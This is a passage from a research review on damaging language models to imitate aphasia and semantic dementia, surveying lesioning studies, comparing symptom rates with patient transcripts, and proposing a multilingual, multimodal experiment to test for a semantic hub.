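Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to contain as little information about brain activity as possible while keeping word prediction steady. The comparison models went through the same training with the brain images in shuffled order. Overall, the models that had lost the brain-related information did worse on more than 200 language tests, with the largest losses in meaning and grammar, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker. It is therefore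 feasible to compare models that predict words equally well, but here too grammar suffered along with meaning.

### Imitating aphasia

Most attempts to give language models a disorder have imitated aphasia after a stroke, usually Broca's aphasia, with halting and ungrammatical speech, or Wernicke's aphasia, with fluent speech that makes little sense. Some researchers use models in which many layers contain dozens of small networks, called experts, only a few of which process any one token. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disabled the experts most involved in learning from patients' speech. This lowered scores on a clinical test of aphasia more systematically than random damage of the same size did.

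*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports the closest match to semantic dementia in this work. Impairing the 10% of experts most important for meaning cut a semantic score from 0.57 to 0.11, but the model still produced fluent, empty phrases such as "understand the process of a process". When more than 20% were impaired, the text became incoherent. However, the score had fallen almost to its lowest level by 10% and then levelled off, whereas patients lose knowledge gradually over years. A single score also can't show which concepts were lost first.

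A damaged language model's output is easily mistaken for a patient's speech. In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) zeroed the top 1% of parameters in one component at a time, using gradients to choose the parameters, much as Cui and colleagues did. They compared the output with patients' speech and concluded from the resemblance that semantic deficits are easier to produce than grammatical ones. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested essentially the same method and found that it produced the intended kind of aphasia in only 2 of 42 settings. Human experts judged output from lesions of this type to be scrambled machine text.

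A new method in the same study switched off attention heads, the parallel units that do a layer's attention, until a classifier trained on patients' speech labelled the model's output as the target disorder. It succeeded in 38 of the 42 settings. This shows that losing certain heads can imitate a disorder, but not that models tend to break down this way, because the search continued until it found a match. The heads whose loss imitated one type of aphasia also overlapped heavily with those for another.

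Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed parts of five models with about a billion parameters each, one component of one layer at a time, rather than searching for a match. They scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia and compared these with 6,000 transcripts from people, 5,000 of them with aphasia.

| Symptom | Human transcripts | Damaged models |
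|---|---|---|
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The damaged models almost never had trouble finding words or produced empty speech, which of the symptoms scored come closest to semantic dementia. The damage that caused semantic or grammatical symptoms was mostly in the first half of the layers, with grammatical symptoms peaking in the very first layers. This counts against a middle stage that holds meaning and little else. However, another language model scored the symptoms, and the damaged models always chose their most probable next word, which encourages repetitive loops. Damaging one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms, so larger models may need wider damage to show symptoms.

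### Do rare and specific things go first?

Anand and colleagues mention a patient who was shown a picture of an elephant four times over a year and a half and called it "elephant", "horse", "horse" and finally "animal". Picture naming is the obvious test for the same decline in a model. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of one of LLaVA's 40 layers at a time and left its image encoder intact. Damage to the first ten layers mostly produced no answer, and damage to the last ten or so often produced invented words. Wrong names with a related meaning came mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29.

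That is a promising location for a hub. The researchers had 200,000 runs to choose from, which weakens the more striking claim that some version of the damage matched at least six of the seven response rates for 97.8% of 278 stroke patients. With only five random settings per patient, the figure was 35%, against 26% for artificial profiles that did not preserve how the error types occur together.

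A damaged model can make each type of error as often as patients do and still fail on different pictures. A follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), ranked 175 pictures by how hard they were for 88 patients and for LLaVA. The rankings correlated at 0.13 before any damage to LLaVA and at 0.50 when averaged over many kinds of damage. The correlation was highest, at 0.51, for damage to layer 22. "Stethoscope" and "microscope" were hard for both the patients and LLaVA.

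Those words are less familiar than "dog", but they are also longer, and the match was much closer for long words (0.66) than for short ones (0.42). The damaged model also often failed on "ball", "iron" and "rake", which patients name easily, because it misread the drawings. All the patients had had strokes, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence about semantic dementia. Since every answer was a single word, the test couldn't show whether grammar survived.

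None of these studies of language models shows that rare, atypical and specific knowledge is lost first. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) offers a faint hint that it might be, although it tested memorised strings of words rather than concepts. Removing redundant attention heads made models reproduce much less of this text, but they predicted ordinary text about as well as before. *Giving Deep Neural Networks Semantic Dementia* (Ufer, 2021) did try to imitate the disease, but in two image classifiers, and its test left out overly general names such as "animal".

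The pattern may not appear in a model that stops learning. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues taught a small network the features of objects in a hierarchy, then deleted its hidden units step by step (*Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, 2025). The table gives the error as a percentage of a naive model's error.

| After each deletion | Most general features | Most specific features |
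|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58% | 80% |
| Retraining | 0% | 62.5% |

When the damaged network was retrained, it kept what most objects had in common and lost what set them apart, as patients do. Without retraining, it lost knowledge at every level at once. Rogers and colleagues' network lost specific names first even without retraining, perhaps because it had to pass a threshold to give a name at all. Whichever explanation is right for patients, they go on learning while the disease spreads, and the damaged language models did not. A language model that isn't retrained after damage might therefore fail to show the pattern even if it had a hub.

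### The missing experiment

A better test would use a model that handles pictures and several languages, and damage only the middle layers, where the representations of translations and matching pictures are most alike. The damage should increase in small steps. Damaging early and late layers enough to raise perplexity by the same amount would show whether the location matters. The image encoder should stay intact so that the model still receives visual input from the picture.

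Damaging the weights of a middle layer may not be enough, because information that earlier layers have already retrieved can bypass it unchanged through the skip connections. Researchers should therefore also try adding noise to the hidden states.

Researchers should present the same few hundred concepts as English, Chinese and French words, as pictures and as descriptions, and have the model name them, match them and list their features. Familiarity, typicality and specificity need to vary separately, which is easier to arrange if the model's training text is public, because researchers can count how often each word occurs. Feature lists would also reveal errors like the one in Anand and colleagues' study, where a patient gave a duck four legs. The patient filled in a missing detail with what is typical of animals, which is more informative than leaving the detail out.

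For grammar, researchers could use pairs of sentences of which only one is correct, along with simple repetition. Scores on different tasks need a common scale, because a model can get half of the sentence pairs right by guessing but almost no names. If $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the level expected from guessing, the share of an ability that survives is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{damaged}} - c}{a_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

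A fall from 90% to 80% on sentence pairs and a fall from 80% to 60% on naming both give 0.75, so they count as equal losses.

If a damaged model lost "poodle" before "animal", that would not be enough to identify a hub, because any system that represents similar things in similar ways will tend to confuse them first when it gets noisy. The evidence would be stronger if the model lost the same concepts in every language and when shown pictures, even among concepts that are equally common in the training text. Testing this would also help to show whether a model stores what it knows about a thing once or separately for each language.

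| If the middle layers hold | Concepts lost across languages and pictures | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| A hub for meaning | The same ones | Mostly survives |
| Separate stores that use the same coordinates | Different ones | Mostly survives |
| General machinery for language | Either | Fails too |

Researchers should run the experiment twice, once with the model frozen and once with brief further training on ordinary text after each step of damage. Longer training could let undamaged layers take over the damaged part's function. The purpose-built network in *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* gives some idea of what a positive result would look like. Damage to only its anterior temporal area made the parts specific to a category of meaning decline faster than the core language areas.
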